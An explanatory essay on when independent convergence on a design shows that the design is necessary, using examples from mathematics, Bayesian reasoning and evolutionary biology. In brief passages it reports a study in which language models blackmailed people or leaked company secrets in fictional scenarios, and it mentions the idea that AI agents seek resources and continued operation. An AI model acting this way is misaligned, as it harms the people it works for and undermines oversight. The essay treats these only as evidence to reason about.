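# When does independent convergence on a design show that the design is necessary?

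## What does it mean to infer necessity from convergence?

Convergence occurs when several parties or processes, such as inventors, companies, animal lineages or computer programs, arrive at the same design, whatever the reason. The design may be a machine, an organ, a way of calculating or a clause in a rulebook. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus separately, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent applications for the telephone at nearly the same time. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* includes both among its prominent examples. Biologists have a much longer list, including the repeated evolution of eyes and wings. People are tempted to conclude from such cases that the design was bound to appear because nothing else would have worked.

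The simplest version of the argument is that if several parties reached design D separately, the task requires D. *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar but more cautious argument. The study placed language models (programs that read and write text) from several developers in fictional office scenarios. Some of the models resorted to blackmail or leaked company secrets when they had no harmless way to reach their goals. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that the consistency across developers suggests "this is not a quirk of any particular company's approach" but a deeper risk. This is a much weaker claim than necessity. The consistency is evidence against a fault peculiar to one company, but the cause could still be anything that all the companies have in common.

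To get all the way to "the task requires D", one needs four premises:

1. The parties faced the same task.
2. They ended with the same design, under a description precise enough to matter.
3. They got there independently: neither influenced the other, and no shared source supplied the design to both.
4. If some other design would have done the job, at least one of them would probably have ended with it.

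The inference depends mainly on the premise about other designs, which people seldom state. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, identify similar unstated premises in biology, where some writers cite convergence against Stephen Jay Gould, the palaeontologist who held that life would turn out radically different if it could start over. For repeated convergence to count against Gould, the same problems must also recur throughout the history of life, few solutions must exist, and lineages must be able to reach those solutions from whatever body plan they inherited.

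Whether a design counts as necessary also depends on how specifically we describe it. Powell and Mariscal call the number of details that converging designs share "specificity", so blubber is more specific than insulation. A looser description makes a claim of necessity easier to defend but less interesting. Warm-blooded animals in cold seas probably need insulation, but they do not all need blubber, since sea otters manage with fur.

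The number of independent inventions depends on how strictly we define "independent". *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) lists five independent inventions of attention, a component that lets a neural network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others. The count drops to four if we include only inventions in different fields of application with no author in common. Even four may be too high, because researchers in different fields can still read the same papers.

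### Necessary for what?

A design is necessary only relative to a task, an environment and a set of starting materials. In a snowy valley where the only building material is light timber, a house may need a steep roof. A flat roof in a desert town or on steel beams next door isn't evidence against this, because the environment or the materials are different. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett expresses this kind of necessity as a conditional: anyone who wants to achieve a certain goal must, given the circumstances, do a certain thing. The more universal the circumstances are, the more widely the necessity applies.

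The task is easy to misdescribe. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins discusses the philosopher Carl Hempel's account of the heartbeat. The heartbeat circulates the blood, which supplies nutrients and removes waste, and the organism cannot work properly without both. On this account, the supply and the removal are necessary, and a beating heart is one way to secure them. Surgeons can also keep a patient alive for hours with a mechanical pump.

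Different environments place different demands on systems, and *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies this idea to brains and artificial neural networks. It predicts that systems will resemble each other to the extent that the demands on them overlap, so a system that differs from the rest may be suited to different circumstances.

Whether a design is necessary can depend on the starting materials. In mathematics, these are the operations a method is allowed to use, and the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, provides an exact example. The standard fast method, which dates from 1965, transforms N samples in about N log N operations. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) recounts that Jacques Morgenstern showed in 1973 that N log N operations are necessary as long as no constant in the calculation is larger than one. In November 2026,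 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that without this limit, when each operation can form a weighted sum of two earlier values with any weights, roughly N times the square root of log N operations are enough, and no method can use substantially fewer.

The starting materials also include history. Dennett separates deep reasons, which come from physics, mathematics or logic, from shallow ones, which come from some past accident that ruled out the other options. Given the keyboards and habits that already exist, people who type for a living today nearly have to know the QWERTY layout. But when the first typewriters were being built, QWERTY was contingent, meaning that it depended on a history that could easily have gone otherwise. People who disagree about whether QWERTY "had to" win may therefore be assuming different starting dates.

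### Four grades of necessity

With task, environment and materials all fixed, people still use "necessary" for claims of very different strength.

In the strongest sense of necessity, no alternative is possible. Dennett calls this a "forced move", a chess term for the only move that avoids disaster. His biological example is metabolism. Complex molecules break down over time, so a living thing has to take in fresh material to last.

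In the next weaker grade of necessity, alternatives exist but perform worse. Roman numerals can record a shopkeeper's takings, but they make long division much harder. Whether place-value notation counts as necessary therefore depends on how the task is defined. It isn't necessary for writing down numbers, but it may be for dividing six-digit numbers on paper within a minute. Raising the standard far enough can make a better design the only one that passes, so a claim of this grade is empty unless it includes the standard.

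Other alternatives exist but are harder to find. Schoolchildren multiply long numbers by multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps for n-digit numbers. According to *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (Murtagh, 2026), mathematicians believed for millennia that this was the fastest method. In 1960 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov presented the n² limit as a formal conjecture at a Moscow seminar. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, refuted it within a week.

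To multiply 12 by 34, the school method needs four small products: 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4. Karatsuba's method computes 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting the 3 and the 8 from 21 leaves 10, which is the sum of the two products it skipped. The answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408, found with three multiplications instead of four. For longer numbers, the method splits each number in half and applies the same trick to each of the three smaller products, so the share of multiplications it avoids grows with the length of the numbers.

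At the bottom, the alternatives are just as good and nobody happened to choose them. The shapes of numerals are an example. Dennett points out that some other squiggle would serve as well as "5" for the number five. If we met extraterrestrials who wrote our numerals, we would be sure of a historical connection.

Strictly, only the top grade is necessity, because one working alternative refutes the claim that the task requires D. The hard-to-find grade is still useful for prediction. If everyone who searches in the usual way finds D first, a forecaster can safely predict that the next newcomer will too, even though D is not necessary. Authors sometimes claim the top grade outright, although similarity alone would fit any of the four. *Emergence via Phase Transitions* (2026) treats similarities among neural networks and among yeast species as instances of one principle, that competing mechanisms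 collapse to a unique outcome determined by physical constraints alone.

### What an arrival at D can show

Each arrival at D is direct evidence that D does the task well enough for someone to keep it and that D can be reached from at least one starting point. But D is necessary only if every other design would fail, including the great majority that nobody has built. Even a hundred arrivals at D would not test any of those other designs.

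Inferring necessity from convergence assumes that a workable rival would have turned up by now. Kolmogorov knowingly relied on this assumption when he thought that if a better way to multiply existed, someone would already have discovered it, as the University of Seville's *Multiplication is easier than you might think* reports. The Conversation's *Multiplication of two numbers is easy, right?* calls this a textbook argument from ignorance, which is a little harsh. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2013) conclude in *The No Alternatives Argument* that a failure to find alternatives can support a scientific theory. But they caution that the failure alone does not determine how much support it gives, and that the amount may be negligible. Their probability calculation shows that the amount depends roughly on how hard and how widely people looked.

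Multiplication may be a poor test, since generations of pupils learned the school method from their teachers instead of searching for one themselves. The travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is a cleaner case. In 1976 Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a fast method whose route is never more than 1.5 times the shortest, provided that travelling directly between two cities is never longer than going through a third. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) reports that some people thought 1.5 was the best possible figure and tried to prove it. In 2020 three researchers lowered it by 1/10³⁶. Even this tiny improvement shows that the two independent discoveries were evidence only that a fast method could achieve 1.5, not that 1.5 was the limit.

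The same thing then happened again with multiplication. Mathematicians had reduced the number of steps to about n log n, which *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) describes as "widely believed to be optimal". In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that needs slightly fewer. The Fourier result is stronger evidence than such a belief because its lower limit covers every possible arrangement of the permitted operations, including those nobody has built. Counting how many people independently reached the same design cannot rule out those untried arrangements.

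Biology has the same gap between what we observe and what is possible. Powell and Mariscal stress that an outcome can be common in the one history we can observe without being common across the histories that might have happened.

### Other roads to the same design

Designs can converge because of a constraint, meaning a feature of the task or the world that rules out the alternatives. Convergence has at least six other possible explanations, all familiar from ordinary life.

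Independent designs sometimes agree by chance. If two guests arrive at a party in blue shirts, nobody looks for a cause, because most people own clothes in only a few colours. Agreement should surprise us more when there were more equally good options, so we would be astonished if two independently invented sets of numerals matched.

Copying is the most likely explanation for a match when there were many options. Dennett repeats a story that the publishers of *Who's Who* include a few invented people in the book. If one of those people appears in a competitor's volume, the competitor copied the entry instead of researching it.

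Two parties can agree without any contact because they share a source. For example, two neighbours who have never spoken might bring identical cakes to the village fair because both followed the recipe on the same brand of flour. Neither copied the other, but the match is still very weak evidence that a cake must be baked that way.

A common incentive is a reward or penalty that pushes everyone to one choice even though others would do the task. For example, if examiners give marks for writing five paragraphs, pupils at schools hundreds of miles apart will write five-paragraph essays, but four or seven paragraphs could explain the subject just as well.

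As Karatsuba's case shows, people can converge on a design because it is easy to find, even if other designs would work. Many peoples count in tens, most likely because they began with their fingers, but the Maya used base twenty and computers use base two. *Representation biases* (2025) raises the same possibility for neural networks, which may agree mainly because the easiest features dominate in all of them. Real constraints on what such systems can learn could also explain the agreement.

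Finally, the agreement may come from selective counting. People remember the day a friend rang just as they were thinking of that friend, and forget the other days. Lists of simultaneous inventions carry a similar risk. The one that Ogburn and Thomas compiled in 1922, which Clancy mentions, has nearly 150 entries, but such a list leaves out discoveries made only once.

Several of these explanations can hold at once, so ruling out one does not rule out the others. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, argue from the fact that artificial image-recognition networks can predict the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. They write that this convergence "is not a coincidence", and they are surely right, but that rules out only chance. They also consider the objection that brains and networks meet similar images and solve similar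 tasks. They answer that evolution and computer training are such different processes that a shared constraint must be selecting the result. How far this answer succeeds depends on whether the images count as a shared source or as part of the environment in which the design is supposed to be necessary.

### Four cases from artificial intelligence

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train the network by giving it examples, called training data, while an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to reduce the network's errors. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, largely using web pages and books. Competing companies train their models on much of the same web text, then train them further to follow instructions.

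Some theorists hold that an agent with almost any goal will seek the same instrumental goals, such as resources or continued operation, because these help with other goals. Tests like Anthropic's can seem to confirm this, since models from competing companies misbehaved in similar ways.

A representation is the pattern of internal numbers a neural network uses to encode an input, such as a photograph of a dog. Researchers have found that separately trained networks often develop similar representations. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes that the networks are converging on a single model of the world behind the data.

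A language model only produces text, so developers make it act by running it inside a harness, also called a scaffold. The harness is a program that calls the model in a loop, gives it memory and tools such as a file editor, and sets permissions that limit what it may do. Coding agents, which combine a model and a harness to write and repair software, have much the same structure across competing companies.

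A frontier safety policy is an AI company's published rules for testing its strongest models and responding to dangerous capabilities. Different companies' policies share many elements, perhaps because managing the danger requires them or because the companies read one another's documents and face the same governments.

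## How much should repeated arrival raise our confidence?

Suppose six builders each build a house in a snowy valley, and all six houses have steep roofs. We would expect this if every other kind of roof collapsed under the snow. But we might also see it if flat and domed roofs worked just as well and the builders all chose steep ones by chance, or because they had trained under the same master. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how unlikely six steep roofs would be if other roofs also worked.

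The Bayes factor measures how much evidence should change our confidence in a hypothesis. It is how many times more probable the evidence is under that hypothesis than under its rival. We multiply the odds we gave the hypothesis beforehand by the Bayes factor to get our updated odds.

### The Bayes factor for necessity

Suppose k parties did the task and all of them used design D. If D is necessary, nobody could have done the task without it, so the probability that all k used D is 1.

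If D is optional, the parties could have come to agree in two ways. Say that a party choosing for itself picks D with probability q. Then k parties choosing separately all pick D with probability q multiplied by itself k times, or qᵏ. But there is also some probability, c, that all of them took their design from one shared source. The source picked D with probability q, and everyone else followed. Weighting each route by its probability gives cq + (1 − c)qᵏ, so

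Bayes factor = 1 / (cq + (1 − c)qᵏ)

When c is 0, the Bayes factor is 1/qᵏ, and each new arrival multiplies the odds by 1/q. When c is 1, it is 1/q however many parties there are, because all the copies count as a single arrival. When c is between 0 and 1, qᵏ shrinks towards zero as k grows but cq stays fixed, so the Bayes factor can never exceed 1/(cq).

Say that what we know about snow and timber gave steep roofs a 10% chance of being necessary, which is odds of 1 to 9. If they are optional, 30% of builders would choose one, and there is a 10% chance that all six builders learned from the same master. Then cq is 0.03, while (1 − c)q⁶ is only about 0.0007. The Bayes factor is about 33, the new odds are 33 to 9, and the probability that steep roofs are necessary is now 78%. Other values of q and c give very different answers, all starting from 10%:

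| Chance of picking D if optional (q) | Chance of one shared source (c) | After 1 house | After 3 houses | After 6 houses | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 27% | 80% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 27% | 67% | 78% | 79% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 27% | 40% | 42% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 11% | 13% | 17% | 100% |

If there is even a 10% chance that the builders learned from the same master, a thousand more houses would raise our confidence only from 78.4% to 78.7%. Finding out where the builders trained would be far more useful.

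In the bottom row, the builders share no source, but the evidence is still weak. If steep roofs are the easiest to build, or the local insurer gives a discount for them, nine builders in ten might choose one even if it weren't necessary. It would then take 42 independent builders to reach 90% confidence, compared with four when q is 0.3.

In practice we don't know q. If we treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the average of q⁶ is 1/7, so six independent builders give a Bayes factor of only 7 and a probability of 44%. The factor is this low because each new steep roof is evidence that steep roofs are necessary, but also that builders often choose them even when they aren't.

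The more details the designs share, the lower q is. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) gives a courtroom example in which two independent eyewitnesses tell the same unusual story. Either might have made it up, but two liars would be very unlikely to invent the same odd story separately, so the two testimonies together can be stronger evidence than the sum of each taken alone.

A low q can produce a large Bayes factor without making necessity likely. Suppose all six houses also have an owl carved over the door. Six builders would almost never choose this separately, so the Bayes factor for "the owl is necessary" can be huge. But we gave a structurally necessary owl almost no chance to begin with, and a common master explains the owls well. Once we suspect a common master, we should also raise c for the roofs, which makes the steep roofs weaker evidence of necessity than they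 seemed before we noticed the owls.

### When agreement is too good

A small chance of a shared fault weakens the evidence from repeated agreement more than most people would guess. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated this effect for police identity parades. They used experimental error rates, with witnesses picking out a guilty suspect about 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then added a 1% chance that the parade is flawed, for example because the suspect looks conspicuous, in which case 90% of witnesses choose the suspect whether guilty or not.

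Real witnesses make mistakes, so a long run of unanimous identifications suggests that the identity parade was faulty. Starting from a 50% chance of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring us to 95%, and after the first few, each additional one lowers the probability of guilt. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is faulty in this way, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues point out that the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict.

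In the builders example, our confidence levels off but never falls, because the formula assumes that necessity would produce perfect agreement. This assumption is often too strict. Even if snow rules out flat roofs, we might expect a surveyor to record a roof incorrectly now and then, or a flat roof to survive a few mild winters. If a large survey contains no exceptions of this kind, we should wonder how the surveyor collected the data.

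### How many cases do we really have?

The formula treats sharing as all or nothing, but most parties fall somewhere in between. Two builders may have had different masters and still have read some of the same books. Statisticians deal with this by asking how many fully independent cases would carry the same information. For n cases, the answer is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two cases. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match.

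The formula comes from how errors average out. If n independent measurements each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the average has a larger variance, σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The effective number is the number of independent measurements that would give this same variance.

Twelve cases with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 12/6.5, or about 1.8, independent cases. Adding more cases barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives limits of this kind for sources with correlated errors. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, gives the example of ten similar experts who may tell us no more than two or three independent ones. The formula gives the same result when the correlation is only about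 0.26 to 0.44.

The effective number still overstates the evidence from unanimous agreement. In the builders' case, if steep roofs are optional, the correlation between any two builders' choices is c. With c at 0.1, six builders count as four, and four independent builders would raise our confidence to 93%, but the full calculation gave 78%. The discrepancy arises because the effective number measures how well errors cancel in an average and doesn't account for a shared source making all the builders agree.

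We also cannot estimate ρ from six identical roofs, because estimating a correlation requires some variation. We would have to estimate it from other choices the same builders made, preferably ones where we know that several options work.

### What the list leaves out

So far we have assumed that the six houses are a fair sample of the houses standing in the valley. If they instead came from a book called *Steep Roofs of the Valley*, they would all have steep roofs whether or not other roofs work. The Bayes factor would then be 1, and the six houses would be no evidence that steep roofs are necessary.

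Milder selection also weakens the evidence a lot. Suppose 30% of the standing houses have steep roofs, but a house with any other roof is only a tenth as likely to get into the records. Steep roofs then make up 0.3/(0.3 + 0.07), or 81%, of the recorded houses. Six recorded steep roofs with no shared source give a Bayes factor of 3.5 instead of about 1,370, so our confidence rises from 10% to 28% rather than to 99%.

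People can also choose the feature after looking at the houses. If a house has 200 yes-or-no features and each builder decides each one by coin toss, six houses will all agree on about six features by luck. A writer who describes only those features could make them look necessary.

Only some failed attempts matter. Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, a translation of a 1998 article, explains why, using the sociologist Theda Skocpol's work on revolutions. Skocpol's claim, simplified, is that a social revolution can happen only if the state is in crisis. To test this, we should collect revolutions and check whether each one had a crisis. A crisis without a revolution, as perhaps in the United States in 1876, shows that a crisis isn't enough to cause a revolution, but not that a revolution can happen without a crisis.

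We can therefore study only successes, as long as we include every success whatever its design. Steep-roofed houses that fell down are irrelevant to whether steep roofs are necessary. It still helps to record any flat-roofed houses that fell down, because otherwise we can't tell whether flat roofs fail or nobody has tried one.

A single genuine exception reduces the Bayes factor for necessity to zero, and finding more steep roofs cannot raise it. Defenders of the claim then have to argue that the exception doesn't count.

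This happened with Skocpol's theory. Dion discusses a test by the political scientist Barbara Geddes, who looked for Latin American revolutions that had followed a defeat in war or a loss of territory within 20 years. Bolivia's 1952 revolution had, but Mexico's in 1910 and Nicaragua's in 1979 had not. Geddes accepted that a looser measure of foreign threat might cover both exceptions, but said that it would also cover dozens of cases with no revolution. Dion replies that those dozens are irrelevant to a claim of necessity. That is logically correct, but it leaves out q. If nearly every country counts as threatened, we would expect to find a threat before each revolution even if threats weren't necessary, so the Bayes factor falls towards 1. A loose enough definition can remove the exceptions to almost any claim of necessity, but the cases then provide almost no evidence for the claim.

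### Is varied evidence always better?

In the builders' formula, lowering c always raises the Bayes factor, because q is larger than qᵏ. This fits what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, the claim that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. The thesis isn't always true.

Bovens and Hartmann give counterexamples in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. They imagine an instrument that is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, which gives positive results at a fixed rate whatever the truth is. Suppose the instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and a randomiser gives a positive result 20% of the time. We have one positive result and can get a second from the same instrument or from a new one.

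In a simplified version, the instrument tests the hypothesis directly. It has a 0.2 chance of being reliable, and otherwise it is a randomiser that gives a positive result with probability 0.2. The probability of two positives from the same instrument is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.232, if the hypothesis is true, and 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.032, if it is false, so the Bayes factor is 7.25. With two separate instruments, the probabilities are 0.36² and 0.16², and the Bayes factor is only about 5.1. The single instrument gives stronger support because a randomiser would rarely give two positives in a row, so the repeat is good evidence that the instrument works. In general, two positives from one instrument are stronger evidence than one positive from each of two instruments whenever the chance that an instrument is unreliable, multiplied by the chance that a randomiser gives a negative result, is more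 than a half.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science seldom behave like this. If we run the same statistical calculation twice on the same flawed data, we get the same wrong answer. In 2011 the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Repeating the measurement with identical equipment would have given little reassurance, because any hidden bias would have been repeated too. A second team, ICARUS, used the same neutrino beam but a different detector, so it could reveal a fault in OPERA's. The cause turned out to be a defect in OPERA's detector.

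Claveau therefore replaces the randomiser with a source that is stuck on "yes" or stuck on "no", so a second report from the same source adds nothing. With the numbers above, the Bayes factor for two reports from one source falls from 7.25 to 2.25, while two independent sources still give about 5.1. Fully independent sources now always give stronger support than a fully shared one. Claveau also found that making partly independent sources slightly more independent could sometimes weaken the support, but only if each source had less than an 18% chance of being reliable.

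Better sources don't remove the problem entirely. Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* considers a hypothesis with two observable consequences, each of which occurs 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. The source is 75% likely to be reliable, and if it isn't, there is a 33% chance that it is stuck on "yes". We start with 50% confidence in the hypothesis, and a report that the first consequence occurred raises it to 79%. The same source then reports the second consequence too, and our confidence drops to 67%. Even a true hypothesis would seldom produce both consequences, so the second "yes" suggests that the source is stuck. If we had asked about the first consequence again, our confidence would have stayed at 79%.

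Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb. They also report many cases in which partly independent sources give weaker support as they become more independent, even when the sources are probably reliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, disputes these failures because the measure of partial independence behind them gives some combinations of events a negative probability, which is impossible. Landes proposes a simpler measure that mixes full sharing and full independence in some proportion, as c does in the builders' formula. In the models Landes tested with two reports, this measure produces no new failures of the thesis.

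This reply is good but limited, as Landes acknowledges. It doesn't affect Bovens and Hartmann's counterexamples, which compare one instrument with two fully independent ones, or the drop from 79% to 67%, since that example involves no partial independence. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, found another kind of failure with sources that are biased but still respond somewhat to the truth. Repeating a study can then be better than varying it, but only if a biased study separates true hypotheses from false ones better than an unbiased study does, which should be rare.

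The strength of a convergence argument depends mainly on what a shared source would do if D were optional. Six builders who copy one master will all build the master's roof, so the copies add no evidence, as with Claveau's stuck source. Bovens and Hartmann's randomiser is more like a single builder who throws away the plans and starts afresh each time. If this builder chose roofs on a whim, ten fresh starts would produce a mixture. Ten steep roofs therefore rule out whim, though the builder may still be building them out of habit.

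Claveau and Grenier's example is a warning about convergence that seems to turn up everywhere. A surveyor might report that builders have converged on steep roofs in a snowy valley, and then report the same from a desert town and a tropical island. If steep roofs are necessary because of snow, we had no reason to expect them in the other two places, so the extra reports should make us ask what the surveyor counts as steep.

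## What has biology learned from repeated evolution?

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life's history to some early point and letting it run again. He expected a completely different living world and wrote, "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again." He based the argument on the animals of the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, which had a wide variety of body plans. Many of these lineages died out. Gould saw nothing in the survivors that would have let a biologist predict their survival, and concluded that the extinctions were more or less a lottery. Later animals could evolve only from the body plans that survived.

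As Powell and Mariscal point out, Gould accepted that physics limits the general forms of organisms, but thought that "the channels are so broad relative to the details that fascinate us". A large animal that swims fast will probably have a streamlined body in any replay of evolution, but it may not have a backbone. On their reading, Gould claimed that most of the outcomes that interest biologists would be missing from the vast majority of possible evolutionary histories.

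The palaeontologist Conway Morris (2010) argues in *Evolution* that evolution is "remarkably predictable", because unrelated lineages so often evolve the same features. Flight evolved at least twice, and possibly four times, among the theropods, the group of dinosaurs that includes the ancestors of birds. Bacteria and archaea, the two main groups of cells without a nucleus, each evolved a rotating motor that drives a tail-like filament. Some bacteria contain compartments with protein shells strikingly similar to those of viruses. Blount, Lenski and Losos, in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, quote Conway Morris's summary that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited".

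George McGhee's book *Convergent Evolution* gives a similar explanation, that physics and geometry leave only a few ways to solve each problem. For each repeated trait, McGhee provides a table of the lineages that evolved it, as *On the Limits of Diversity* (Klimentidis, 2012) describes. McGhee also predicts that if large, fast swimmers live in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa, they will look much like a porpoise or a shark.

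### Why counting repetitions settles little

Insects and spiders have evolved to resemble ants more than 70 times, but every one of those lineages lived in a world that already had ants. If a replay of life's history produced no ants, it would produce no ant mimics either, so the repetition doesn't show that ant mimicry was bound to appear. Powell and Mariscal make the same point about beetle-attracting flowers, which evolved more than 20 times. We may learn a lot from such repetitions about what happens once ants or beetles exist, but not whether ants or beetles had to exist.

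Other repetitions depend on something inside the organism. *Anolis* lizards have colonised many Caribbean islands and have again and again evolved a similar set of forms, each suited to a particular habitat such as twigs or tree trunks. Some biologists and philosophers treated the islands as replays of evolution and took the result as evidence against Gould. Powell and Mariscal reject this conclusion, arguing that the islands were a badly controlled experiment. The sea kept the lizards apart, but they all started with nearly the same developmental system, the genes and processes that build a body from an egg, and that system may produce some forms more readily than others.

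Powell and Mariscal use the term "Gouldian repetition" for cases where natural selection keeps acting on inherited machinery that could easily have been different. Gould gave the example of crustaceans, which have repeatedly turned their front walking legs into feeding appendages by reusing the same developmental pathways. Gould's theory predicts such repetitions, so McGhee's long tables showing that evolution repeats itself are not enough to refute it. Powell and Mariscal reserve "true convergence" for all other cases.

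Biologists have an older pair of terms for roughly this distinction. Many call it parallel evolution when lineages reach the same trait through the same inherited genes or developmental pathways, and convergent evolution when they reach it through different ones. Others define parallel evolution by how similar the ancestors were. Losos (2011), in *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint*, avoids the dispute by calling every independently evolved similarity convergent, as do Blount and colleagues.

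The distinction matters for our question, but it is hard to apply. Biologists don't agree on whether two different mutations in the same gene count as the same mechanism, a question raised in *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*. And for most reported cases, nobody has yet investigated the genetics, according to *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*.

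### Specificity, independence and scope

Powell and Mariscal propose judging each repeated outcome on three measures instead of counting how often it occurred. The first is how specific the outcome is. Blubber, for example, is more specific than insulation. McGhee's prediction about Europa shows why this matters. If "very similar to a porpoise" means only a body that tapers at both ends, Gould would probably have agreed with the prediction. If it also means a porpoise's fins and tail, the evidence is much weaker, because the known examples are all vertebrates. Squid are streamlined too, but apart from that and their eyes, they look little like porpoises.

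Convergences are less independent the more they rely on the same inherited mechanisms. Stickleback fish in isolated glacial lakes repeatedly lost their pelvic armour through changes that switched off the same gene, *Pitx1*. This shows how sticklebacks tend to evolve, but little about other animals. Where nobody has traced the genes, Powell and Mariscal suggest using the distance between lineages on the family tree as a substitute. A few convergences between very distant groups then count for more than dozens within one family. This measure is rough because distant relatives sometimes share the relevant genes.

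Scope is how common the conditions for an outcome are, and it is limited by the rarest of those conditions. Plants evolved water-carrying vessels far fewer times than they evolved flowers adapted to beetles, but vessels have a much wider scope because water moves through narrow tubes the same way everywhere.

One of Powell and Mariscal's cases is the "hummingbird flower", a red, scentless, trumpet-shaped flower that attracts nectar-feeding birds and has evolved nearly 20 times.

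| Repeated outcome | Specificity | Independence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streamlined body | Low | High | Wide: needs a fluid and a sturdy body |
| Dolphin-like body | High | Low: vertebrates only | Narrow: needs the vertebrate body plan |
| Hummingbird flowers | High | Low: closely related plants | Narrow: needs nectar-feeding birds |
| Image-forming eyes | High | High | Wide: needs light |

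Eyes are the best case against Gould because they score well on all three. Vertebrates, molluscs, relatives of jellyfish and even some single-celled organisms have evolved camera-type eyes, with a lens that focuses light. Gould objected that a gene called *Pax-6* starts the growth of eyes in animals as different as insects and mammals, so their eyes are not really independent. Powell and Mariscal answer that *Pax-6* triggers eye growth but does not determine the features that make the eyes alike, such as the arrangement of lens and retina. This seems right, though they concede that light-sensitive cells may have originated only once. Complex eyes would then be likely in any replay that starts after those cells appeared, but we don't know whether they would be likely in one that starts earlier.

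Most lineages with simple eyespots, about 70 by Powell and Mariscal's count, never evolved a distinct lens. Powell and Mariscal reply that this does not help Gould, who claimed that outcomes such as lensed eyes would not appear at all in thousands of replays. A handful of independent origins is enough to cast doubt on that claim, but it does not show that complex eyes are necessary. They might evolve somewhere in nearly every history of life while animals without them still get by with eyespots.

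### Replaying evolution in the laboratory

Gould lamented that nobody could perform the replay experiment, but microbiologists have since performed it on a small scale. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone, so they began genetically identical. Every day the researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid containing a limited amount of glucose. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later revive. By the time of Blount and colleagues' 2018 review, the experiment had run for more than 65,000 generations.

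All twelve populations evolved larger cells, grew faster and competed much better than their ancestor. Helpful mutations often occurred in the same genes, but seldom at the same position within the gene. The populations also differ a good deal when researchers give them food other than glucose. They look less alike the more closely we examine them, as we would expect if the environment strongly limited how a bacterium could perform but left many ways to achieve that performance.

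The liquid also contains citrate, which the researchers added for another purpose and which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population began to grow on citrate, and its numbers increased several-fold. None of the other eleven has evolved this ability, although it would be very useful to them.

There were two plausible explanations. The bacteria may have gained this ability through a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time, or through a mutation that worked only in bacteria that had already acquired certain others. To find out, Blount and colleagues revived frozen bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all. If the first explanation were right, early and late samples should have been equally likely to evolve the ability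 again. But only bacteria from generation 20,000 or later did, so the ability must have depended on an earlier mutation.

Later work found that in the original ancestor, growth on citrate would have been a slight advantage, but any mutant that had it would have lost out to others that were rapidly getting better at using glucose. Those improvements then made the citrate trait harmful. Further mutations, some apparently adaptations to the waste product acetate, made it slightly helpful again. By then the big improvements on glucose had stopped, so the first weak citrate users survived long enough to improve.

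Conway Morris accepts that luck played a part here but calls it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and some wild *E. coli* can too, thanks to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the experiment shows that citrate use is rare in nature. It is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, since bacteria that get the ability from a plasmid are closer to copying it than to inventing it. Conway Morris notes that the plasmids fall into at least two distinct classes, which suggests more than one origin but not a great many. The experiment still clearly shows that, from this particular starting point, eleven of twelve identical populations can miss a design that would help them, even after 65,000 generations of facing the same task.

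Other experiments start with populations that already differ. In one, researchers took bacteria from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and moved them to another sugar, maltose. At first they varied greatly in how well they grew, but after 1,000 generations they had become very similar in this respect. Performance also converged in several later experiments, though traces of the earlier history often remained in the genes. In other experiments, the differences persisted.

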